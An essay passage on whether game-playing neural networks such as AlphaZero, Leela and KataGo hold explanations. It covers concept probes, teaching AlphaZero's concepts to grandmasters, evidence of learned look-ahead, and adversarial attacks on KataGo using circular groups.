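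AlphaZero on its own reaches only the weak grade, however well it plays. But a program with explicit rules may not help anyone either. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that learned explicit decision trees for chess endings, but the trees were so complicated that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

Ai and colleagues tested the ultra-strong grade with people. They disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game", in which players take turns occupying cells and win by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two highlighted moves. A program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning. The researchers showed some participants these rules as text and pictures, while others learned without help.

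Short rules that were easy to carry out helped people play significantly better than those who learned alone, but other rules made people play significantly worse than they would have with no explanation. Ai and colleagues conclude that a helpful rule has to fit within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complicated the rule is to state and how much a person must keep in mind while using it.

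For a win in two moves, an earlier program, MIGO, learned a rule that amounts to making a move after which your opponent can't win immediately and you can win on your next turn whatever the reply. MIPlain's rule is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third cell is empty. A player can apply MIPlain's rule by looking at the board, without working through the replies. However, the researchers gave MIPlain the concept of a pair.

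Both rules work because the opponent can block only one line per turn, but neither rule includes this reason. If players could place two marks per turn, two pairs would no longer be enough. Someone who understood the reason would see this at once, but someone who had learned only the rule might go on using it. So even the ultra-strong grade doesn't require an explanation in Deutsch's sense, because a rule can improve a pupil's play without including the reason it works.

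### How a concept probe works

AlphaZero doesn't produce rules, so researchers have to work from the numbers inside its network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied a version with twenty main layers. Each layer turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called *activations*, with 256 for each square of the board, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

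A *concept probe* is a simple formula that tries to predict a named concept, such as king safety, from the activations. McGrath and colleagues built their probes like this:

1. They chose a concept and a function that calculates it for any position. Many of these functions came from the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.
2. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of the concept, *c*, in each.
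3. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations, *z*, in one layer.
4. They looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* that made *w·z + b* as close as possible to *c*. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to zero, so that each probe used only a small part of the layer.
5. They tested the formula on 30,000 positions that they had not used to fit it.
6. They repeated all this for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training.

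For concepts with a numerical value, the score of a probe is

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

If the squared errors add up to 200 for always guessing the average and 50 for the probe, then r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one about 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the share of correct answers so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

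The formula has to be simple because all these concepts can be calculated from the board. A complicated enough probe could do the whole calculation itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. The network can put information about the position into a form that a simple formula can use, but it can't add any. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes that took the raw position as input, and others that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

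### What AlphaZero learned, and when

Probes could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Before 16,000 of the network's million training steps, the probe for Stockfish's total score for a position could predict almost nothing. By 64,000 steps, it reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes began to detect many other concepts at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

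The probes also showed where in the network each concept was easiest to read. Whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves. Threats in general became harder to read after the early layers. McGrath and colleagues think the network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the bishop pair (having both bishops) as an example of a concept that became clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers. Perhaps the advantage of two bishops is too small to matter until a program has stopped giving pieces away.

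Some probes failed, and those for concepts about pawns did worst overall. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop, for example, was hard to read in every layer. This may be a fault of the method, since the penalty on weights makes it harder to read anything that depends on many pieces.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for such a capture, because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture.

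The researchers tested which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's judgement of a position by trying to predict the network's value output from them. The numbers of pieces began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the different pieces had settled close to the values that beginners learn from books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached much the same conclusion from watching games. The researchers made copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other, and gave him a hundred random games from each pairing before he saw their other results. He thought the copy from 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, and the copy from 32,000 steps a solid grasp. The copy from 64,000 steps was better at judging king safety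 in unbalanced positions. By 128,000 steps the program judged much more accurately which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the copies played a thousand games from each set. The later copy's advantage was slightly larger in the sharp openings. In the first pair of copies, it was 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, and in the second pair it was 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, which seems right for such small differences.

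AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. Its policy initially rated all twenty possible first moves equally and ended up about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight. In recorded games from before 1800, people nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they took up other openings only gradually. By the end of the twentieth century, top players' first moves were as varied as an even choice among nearly four.

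Separate training runs of AlphaZero could also settle on different strategies. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90 per cent probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to the traditional pawn move. In chess theory, the two replies are considered about equally good. Elton's worry that equally good networks can differ in content therefore applies to AlphaZero, at least in the opening.

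### What a readable concept leaves out

A successful probe shows that activations vary with a concept, but not that the network uses the concept to choose a move. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which can't move away without exposing its king to check. Changing whether the queen can be captured in such a position also changes other things, such as whether the king is in check, so it is hard to establish which of these the network is tracking. The label on a probe can therefore be easy to vary, in Deutsch's terms, because a different concept might fit the same result.

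Researchers have also disagreed about what it means when a concept becomes harder to detect in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a 270-million-weight chess network for six concepts, including control of the centre. Their best probes were right up to about 85 per cent of the time in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by the fifteenth of eighteen layers. They conclude that the deeper layers work in an "alien" way.

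That conclusion seems too strong. If a concept is hard to read in a late layer, the network may have already used it and no longer need it, as McGrath and colleagues suggest for threats. Similarly, someone adding up a bill no longer needs the individual prices once they have the total. The network in this study also learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play, so it is weaker evidence about self-taught programs.

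A more basic limitation is that a probe can find only concepts that people have already named. If AlphaZero had learned something about chess that no person knew, none of these probes would have tested for it.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to get round this limitation in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023 preprint, later published in *PNAS*). They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and look for it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, given by a list of weights, *v*. A position contains more of the concept when *v·z* is higher, where *z* is the layer's activations for that position.

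They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. These were likely to be positions where the program had learned something difficult. For each one, AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it preferred and several worse lines that it had examined. The researchers then looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfied this condition at every step:

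v·z (preferred line) ≥ v·z (worse line)

The researchers assumed that AlphaZero preferred the line because it increased some concept, and *v* is their estimate of that concept. They also ran the calculation with the inequality reversed, because a plan may work by preventing something.

To check the method, the researchers tried a simpler version on concepts that already had names. The condition held in about 90 per cent of new cases for a set of strategic themes that experts had labelled. When the researchers strengthened one of these directions inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides because it shows that changing the activations changes the play.

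Most of the unnamed directions were probably useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter was *teachability*. For each concept, they chose as a "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the student improved, and they compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

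The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of these patterns. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than one concept in fifty passed both filters.

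"Novel" is too strong a word for the concepts that remained. The filter compares positions from games, so a concept could pass because people seldom play that way, even if some of them know about it. Schut and colleagues note that one idea they found, using a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, already occurs in human play. They thought the new part was a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible.

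### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who all are or have been among the strongest players in the world. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. First they tried the puzzles unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines from its search, without a name for the concept or any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

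The paper gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles follow:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 before the lessons to 24 after. All four improved, but one by only a single puzzle. If the lessons had no effect and each player was as likely to do better as worse, all four would still improve about one time in sixteen.

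The study also lacked a control group, so the players may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues accept that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer is often a quiet move on the other side of the board. Comparing them with a second group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The researchers made this comparison for the student network but not for the people. Michie's ultra-strong grade requires a similar comparison, with people who study the data alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that AlphaZero has reached it.

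The players' comments are more informative than their scores. In one puzzle, the natural square for White's undeveloped bishop is e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, then retreats to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The grandmaster had chosen e3 at once. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player called the detour "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans less attractive and "serves as a hook" for White's pawns to attack. In one line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works with the pawn on h6 but would lose if Black had not moved it there.

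This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. With another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later one because Black could keep an extra pawn. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They may have understood the idea well enough to consider it but trusted their usual principles more.

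Schut and colleagues suggest why AlphaZero's choices differ from those of people. It seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other. A person with an advantage often simplifies the position to avoid mistakes, but AlphaZero never gets tired, and its training doesn't reward quick wins.

### Looking ahead without a search

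Concepts such as space or king safety describe the current position. Strong players also think about positions that could arise later, and AlphaZero and Leela have a separate search for this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's policy network also looks ahead when it runs without the search, or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

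"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version could not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move before it plays the knight's move.

Leela's network is a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They first changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. Then they ran the original position through the network, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position. If the network stopped favouring the right move,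 the replaced activations had carried information needed to find it.

The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most important other square, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one where the researchers had changed the position, had an effect equivalent to a fall to about 37 per cent.

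Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. It does so through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of the same kind. Setting that number to zero greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe to predict the player's second move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained the same way on a network with random weights.

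This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide, because when the researchers changed the activations, the network's choice of move changed. But they chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to be necessary, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. They also didn't work out its whole method for doing so.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Information about the player's third move affected the choice of the first, and Cruz also found faint traces of the fourth. When two first moves were about equally good, interfering with the later moves of one line often made the network favour the other, so it seems to consider more than one line. Cruz accepts that these experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern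 matching. But the network seems to use the same mechanism at different distances into the future, which makes it less likely that it relies on a large collection of separate rules.

### Checkmates that the network finds and doesn't play

Leela's network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network's policy would recommend if it stopped after each layer. Later layers generally recommended better moves, and the final layer alone added about 600 rating points. But in thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

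Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found it working much as before, so the fault had to be somewhere else. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The later layers also gave more weight to moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. Favoring such moves is sensible in most games, since most sacrifices lose, but it is a mistake when the sacrifice forces checkmate.

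To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network put less emphasis on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of a large set of forgotten puzzles. Random adjustments of the same size helped much less. The training procedure did not favour the mistake either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its tries to the correct move, and the policy would have learned to copy that if such positions had come up in training.

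This account is closer to Deutsch's idea of an explanation than a list of readable concepts is. It explains a particular kind of mistake as the result of a conflict between two things in the network, a look-ahead mechanism and a preference for safety. It also made a prediction that could have failed. But part of it is still fairly easy to vary, because the account would survive if a slightly different concept replaced "safety". The researchers measured safety with Stockfish's old scoring rules, and adjusting some other concepts also helped, though less consistently.

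In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation in a newer Leela network. They trained simpler components to imitate each part of the network, which let them break its activity into thousands of *features*, few of which are active on any one square. Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded to the same kind of thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's original units.

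Lin and colleagues named some of these features and wrote rules to check the names. One feature responds only to the opponent's knights. Names for more complicated features fit less well. When the feature named "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate" was active, its rule held 67 per cent of the time, but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases where the rule held.

In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and gives another move, a pawn capture, 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the features behind each move and found that the network had represented both the bishop that supports the queen and an enemy rook that seemed to defend. They think the mating move received a lower probability because the network gave too much weight to a defensive consideration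 involving a pawn on g2.

### Who supplies the reason

The question "Why did the program play that move?" can be about chess or about the program. We usually hope the two answers will be related, but in the forgotten puzzles they aren't. Sandmann and colleagues can explain why Leela's network prefers a quiet move to a forced checkmate, even though the quiet move isn't better.

The explanations of the network come from researchers, just as those of the wolf's eye come from biologists. A probe can provide part of an explanation, such as the fact that some activations in the tenth layer vary with king safety. To complete it, someone has to propose what those activations do and why that leads to one move rather than another, then test the proposal by changing the activations.

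In Schut's experiment, AlphaZero produced moves, the researchers' method selected positions that seemed to have something in common, and the grandmasters explained the chess. The player who described the pawn on h6 as a hook explained why the bishop's detour was good, but that may not be what led AlphaZero to choose it. For chess, this hardly matters, because anyone can test the explanation by setting up the position with the pawn on h6 and again with the pawn on h7 and seeing whether White's attack still works. Deutsch, like Popper, judges a theory by how well it stands up to criticism, wherever it came from. How AlphaZero chose the move does matter to someone who wants to know whether it will play well in an unusual position, because a good explanation of the move could be misleading about the program.

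The look-ahead experiments are the best evidence that the network can supply a reason for its moves. The knight sacrifice on g6 is good because Black has to capture and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the activations represent the rook's move, and the network uses them to choose the knight's move, then it contains most of what a player would give as the reason. Deutsch could answer that the network doesn't state its reason, so nobody can criticise that reason until a researcher has decoded it. He could also point to the forgotten puzzles. A player who understood that a sacrifice forces checkmate would not reject it for being risky, but in Leela's network a general tendency to favour safe moves can outweigh the mate. That seems a good reason to say that the network has information about what will happen but doesn't understand why it matters.

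The gap is wider for long-term plans. A line ending in checkmate needs little explanation, but the lines that Schut's grandmasters saw often ended in positions where White was only slightly better, and the players had to work out what White had gained. They succeeded in some cases, so at least part of AlphaZero's strategy could be explained, even though no one had explained it before. The size of that part is unknown. McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activations into patterns without using human concepts, and they could not interpret most of the patterns in the later layers. Those patterns may be too complicated for anyone to explain, or the method may have divided the activations in the wrong places.

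## How far machine strategies hold outside their training

Researchers have decoded only parts of the networks in game programs, but we can test a consequence of Deutsch's account without decoding them. If explanation is what gives knowledge its reach, a strategy that contains no explanation should tend to fail in situations unlike those that shaped it, while a person who understands the game should cope much better.

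Deutsch describes only a tendency, and the genetic code is an exception. A single blunder or success by a program therefore proves little. A network that kept playing well in many kinds of position far from anything in its training would count against his view, as would people whose understanding didn't help them in such positions.

A program may also fail because it had too little practice. This is hard to distinguish from lacking an explanation, because an explanation partly reduces the need for practice. The best clue comes from training the program on examples of the failure, then testing it on similar positions it hasn't seen. A reasonable number of examples should improve its play in those positions if it only lacked practice, but will help little there if it lacks the general idea.

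### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points where the board's lines cross. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties.

Suppose eight white stones form a ring around one empty point. The ring has thirteen liberties, twelve outside and one in the middle. Black has safe stones on eleven of the outside points and now takes the twelfth. White's last liberty is the middle, and a white stone there would only fill it, so Black will play there next and capture the ring. A beginner who knows the rule of capture can work this out without ever having seen a ring, because the rule is the same for groups of any shape.

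Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It learned to place a small group where KataGo would surround it with a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo often fails to detect the danger to the ring when the ring is large.

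| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations, and 10 million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker itself is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. In the games KataGo loses to the attacker, its estimate of its own chances stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

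Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine set up the inner group, let the program surround it, then loosely surrounded the program's ring and made its capture certain before the program reacted, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games this way against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program playing on the server KGS. Pelrine even won after giving it a head start of nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. A much weaker amateur had also reported a success, according to the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

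Pelrine's idea also worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program, running 100,000 simulations per move. The attacking program, without further training, won only 6.1 per cent of its games against it. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won but not how often. Still, it supports the positive half of Deutsch's claim. Someone who can state what is wrong with how KataGo evaluates positions can use that statement against other programs and from starting positions the attacking program never practised.

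David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested a likely cause in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. The network may have learned a shortcut for counting liberties in which information passes from each part of a group to its neighbours. In a ring-shaped group, the information could travel all the way round and be counted twice. Wu thought such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would have done little to replace it with a correct method. He was over 70 per cent confident that this, together with a shortage of examples, was the main reason for the weakness. If he is right, the network is adapted to the positions that usually occur, as a wolf's coat is adapted to the winters its ancestors lived through.

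### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about one self-play game in 1,250 from a position that already contained a ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations. The attacker still relied on rings but built them slightly differently.

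Wu, posting as lightvector, had expected the repair to be slow. Most of the early improvement was in positions a few moves from the capture, and the network would need more rounds of training before it also improved in the earlier positions where the danger begins.

By 2024 the developers had added more examples, including some from newer attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games even when the network ran 65,536 simulations. They also tested two defences of their own.

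One defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker still won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the KataGo it beat.

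The other repair changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so it might have avoided a faulty shortcut that works from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers trained a transformer to professional strength, and a newly adapted attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer used 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits a weakness both sides share.

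The arms race is probably the best evidence for Deutsch's prediction. After plenty of practice against rings, KataGo learned to beat the attackers it practised on, but what it learned carried over poorly to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences look subtle to people and don't make the defence noticeably harder for them. A player who knows why a ring can die doesn't need separate training for a longer ring or one with fewer stones inside.

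KataGo may have needed more varied practice. Each attacker tended to settle on one version of the trick and repeat it, so KataGo trained on many games but few kinds of ring. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments, Wu lists some of the ways these positions can vary: the size of the ring, how secure the group inside it is, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside the first. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces huge numbers of them, and KataGo evaluates them very well. So a network without explanations can become competent across a large family of positions if its practice is varied enough.

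An earlier attack also suggests that neural networks can judge such positions. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that got KataGo's policy, playing without search, to pass when a second pass would end the game and lose it. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move from losing by about 86. The attacker's network had no more of an explanation than KataGo's, but it had trained on such positions, and it predicted that the attacker would win 98.6 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 98.8.

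A better experiment would train a network on many kinds of ring and test it on kinds left out of the training. If the network handled those as well as a person does, the result would be evidence against Deutsch's prediction, at least for Go.

It isn't clear whether the best Go programs still have the weakness in 2026. KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks, and the analysis service AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here*, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei doesn't mention rings, though, and the experiment with the transformer is a good reason not to assume that a new design solves the problem. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on any KataGo network newer than May 2024. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 don't help settle the question, because his plan, according to 观察者网, was to avoid fights and hold secure territory, which is nearly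 the opposite of luring the program into building a ring.

### What search can repair

KataGo's search applies the actual rules of capture, which hold in strange positions as well as ordinary ones. It can therefore find a threat the network has missed if the capture is few enough moves away.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win, and let it search longer. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 simulations, and in eight with 500,000. But an attacker can adapt to longer searches too. In games against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 against a weaker search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations and let it run a billion, but it still chose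 a losing move in all five.

These results weaken the claim that a program is helpless outside its training, because people play against the network and the search together, and the search corrects many of the network's errors. But the part of the program that carried over best was the rules, which people had supplied. MuZero searches with a learned substitute for the rules, so its search might help it less. KataGo has to play out a capture move by move to find it, whereas a person can often count liberties and see that the ring is lost. This difference hardly matters when the capture is three moves away, but becomes important when it is far off and there are many possible moves in between.

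### New rules

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, which involves a rule rather than a shape. To prevent endless games, many versions of Go have a *superko* rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position of the whole board. One of their attackers exploited this rule to win 91 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 simulations. KataGo would needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and superko would then forbid the recapture it needed.

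KataGo's network receives the superko rule as part of its input, but when Wu changed the rule in positions where it mattered, the network's predictions did not change. The rule hardly ever affects the right move, and the same shape is normally harmless, so ignoring the rule barely hurts the network's results in self-play. A person who understands the rule might also overlook it, but someone who notices that a move would repeat the position knows at once that it is illegal, even if they have never faced the situation before. The network's failure seems to come from both a lack of explanation and a lack of practice. Search fixes this fault much more easily than the one with rings, because the sequence takes only two or three moves.

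Changing the rules of a game would be a more direct test. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine variants of chess, including ones that forbid castling, count stalemate as a win or let players capture their own pieces. But they trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, for a million training steps.

Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero for each chess variant because they wanted the best play they could get. They didn't test whether its strategy for ordinary chess would have been useless under the new rules. Their study therefore shows the reach of the training method, but not how quickly a finished strategy gets worse when a rule changes. They did find that the pieces had different values in different variants, so a network that kept its old values would have misjudged some exchanges.

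One of their examples shows how a person can adjust without retraining. In a variant where pawns can move only one square, Black puts a knight on a5. This would look like a mistake in ordinary chess, because White could advance a pawn two squares to b4 and attack two knights at once. Someone who knows why the move is normally bad can see that the new rule prevents that pawn advance. A program that searched with the new rules would probably find this too, since White's reply is only one move away.

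Understanding is much less help in predicting how a whole game will change. Tomašev and colleagues describe two reasonable expectations about chess without castling: the exposed kings might encourage attacks, or players might avoid attacking because their own kings were exposed too. Both accounts start from the same facts about king safety and reach opposite conclusions, so neither is hard to vary. At the first tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89 per cent of the games had a winner, which is more consistent with lively play. The researchers point out that people used to need years of games to answer such questions. Even players with good explanations of ordinary chess needed a lot of new experience to understand this version, so the contrast between programs that need practice and people who understand the game is less sharp than Deutsch's account might suggest.

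### Other board sizes

KataGo comes closer to carrying one strategy over to new conditions, because a single network plays on boards of many sizes. But Wu explains in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released* that training included every square board from 9×9 to 19×19, so a good game on a 12×12 board doesn't show that the network can handle unfamiliar conditions. Wu also built in some of the flexibility himself. His *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how he scaled the random noise in the program's choice of moves to suit the board size.

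Even within that range, one network doesn't play equally well on every board size. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, which the project trained for several months on 9×9 games alone, is much stronger on that board than the general network. The program can run on boards as large as 50×50, but in its 2026 release notes the project recommends specially trained networks for boards larger than 19×19.

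This looks more like a lack of relevant practice than a lack of explanation. The rules of capture are the same on every board, but the balance between corners, edges and centre changes with the board's size, and so does the value of a particular opening. A professional who had played only on the standard board would also have a lot to learn about 9×9. To support Deutsch's prediction, someone would have to show that people lose less skill than KataGo when both move to a board size they have never played.

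### Blocked positions in chess

Chess players have long used *fortresses*, defences that the stronger side can't break, to show that a program lacks understanding. For example, the pawns may lock together across the whole board and leave no gap for an extra rook to reach the enemy king. A person can see this and conclude that the game will be a draw, no matter how long it continues.

A chess program can have trouble recognizing a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot make progress. If it searches thirty moves ahead, it finds only both sides shuffling their pieces, and its evaluation at the end may still favor the stronger side because of its rook. Searching ten moves further gives the same result unless the search reaches a draw under the fifty-move rule. The human argument that the stronger side can never break through covers every continuation at once, which is the kind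 of advantage Deutsch expects an explanation to have.

The example may be going out of date. Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They credit search improvements, including a method that adjusts the program's evaluations according to patterns found during the search. The announcement includes no test positions, so it doesn't show how many fortresses the program still misjudges or how unusual a fortress has to be for the program to misjudge it. The older failures fit Deutsch's prediction well, but the improvement shows that a program can get better at fortresses without being able to explain why the rook can't get in. A blocked position needs to be tested on a current program before it can be used as evidence about today's programs.

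### Human experts in unfamiliar positions

People's skill also depends on what they have seen before. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The experiment tested memory, not the choice of moves, but it suggests that much of a master's ability comes from recognising familiar patterns, which the master may not be able to explain.

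Shin's match against KataGo is a more recent example. KataGo's third move in the first game surprised him so much that he felt like asking for a restart, according to the newspaper report *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026). He said that two moves had made all his preparation worthless and that he never recovered his composure. Prepared openings are partly memorised moves, so Deutsch could say that non-explanatory knowledge failed Shin just as it fails a program.

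The unfamiliar position doesn't fully account for the loss. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin made no mistakes in the opening, and that his lead gradually shrank before a small error at move 90 decided the game. In the deciding game KataGo again abandoned the openings it had used before, but Shin answered calmly and won by eleven and a half points. The surprise in the first game seems to have hurt his preparation and confidence more than his understanding of Go.

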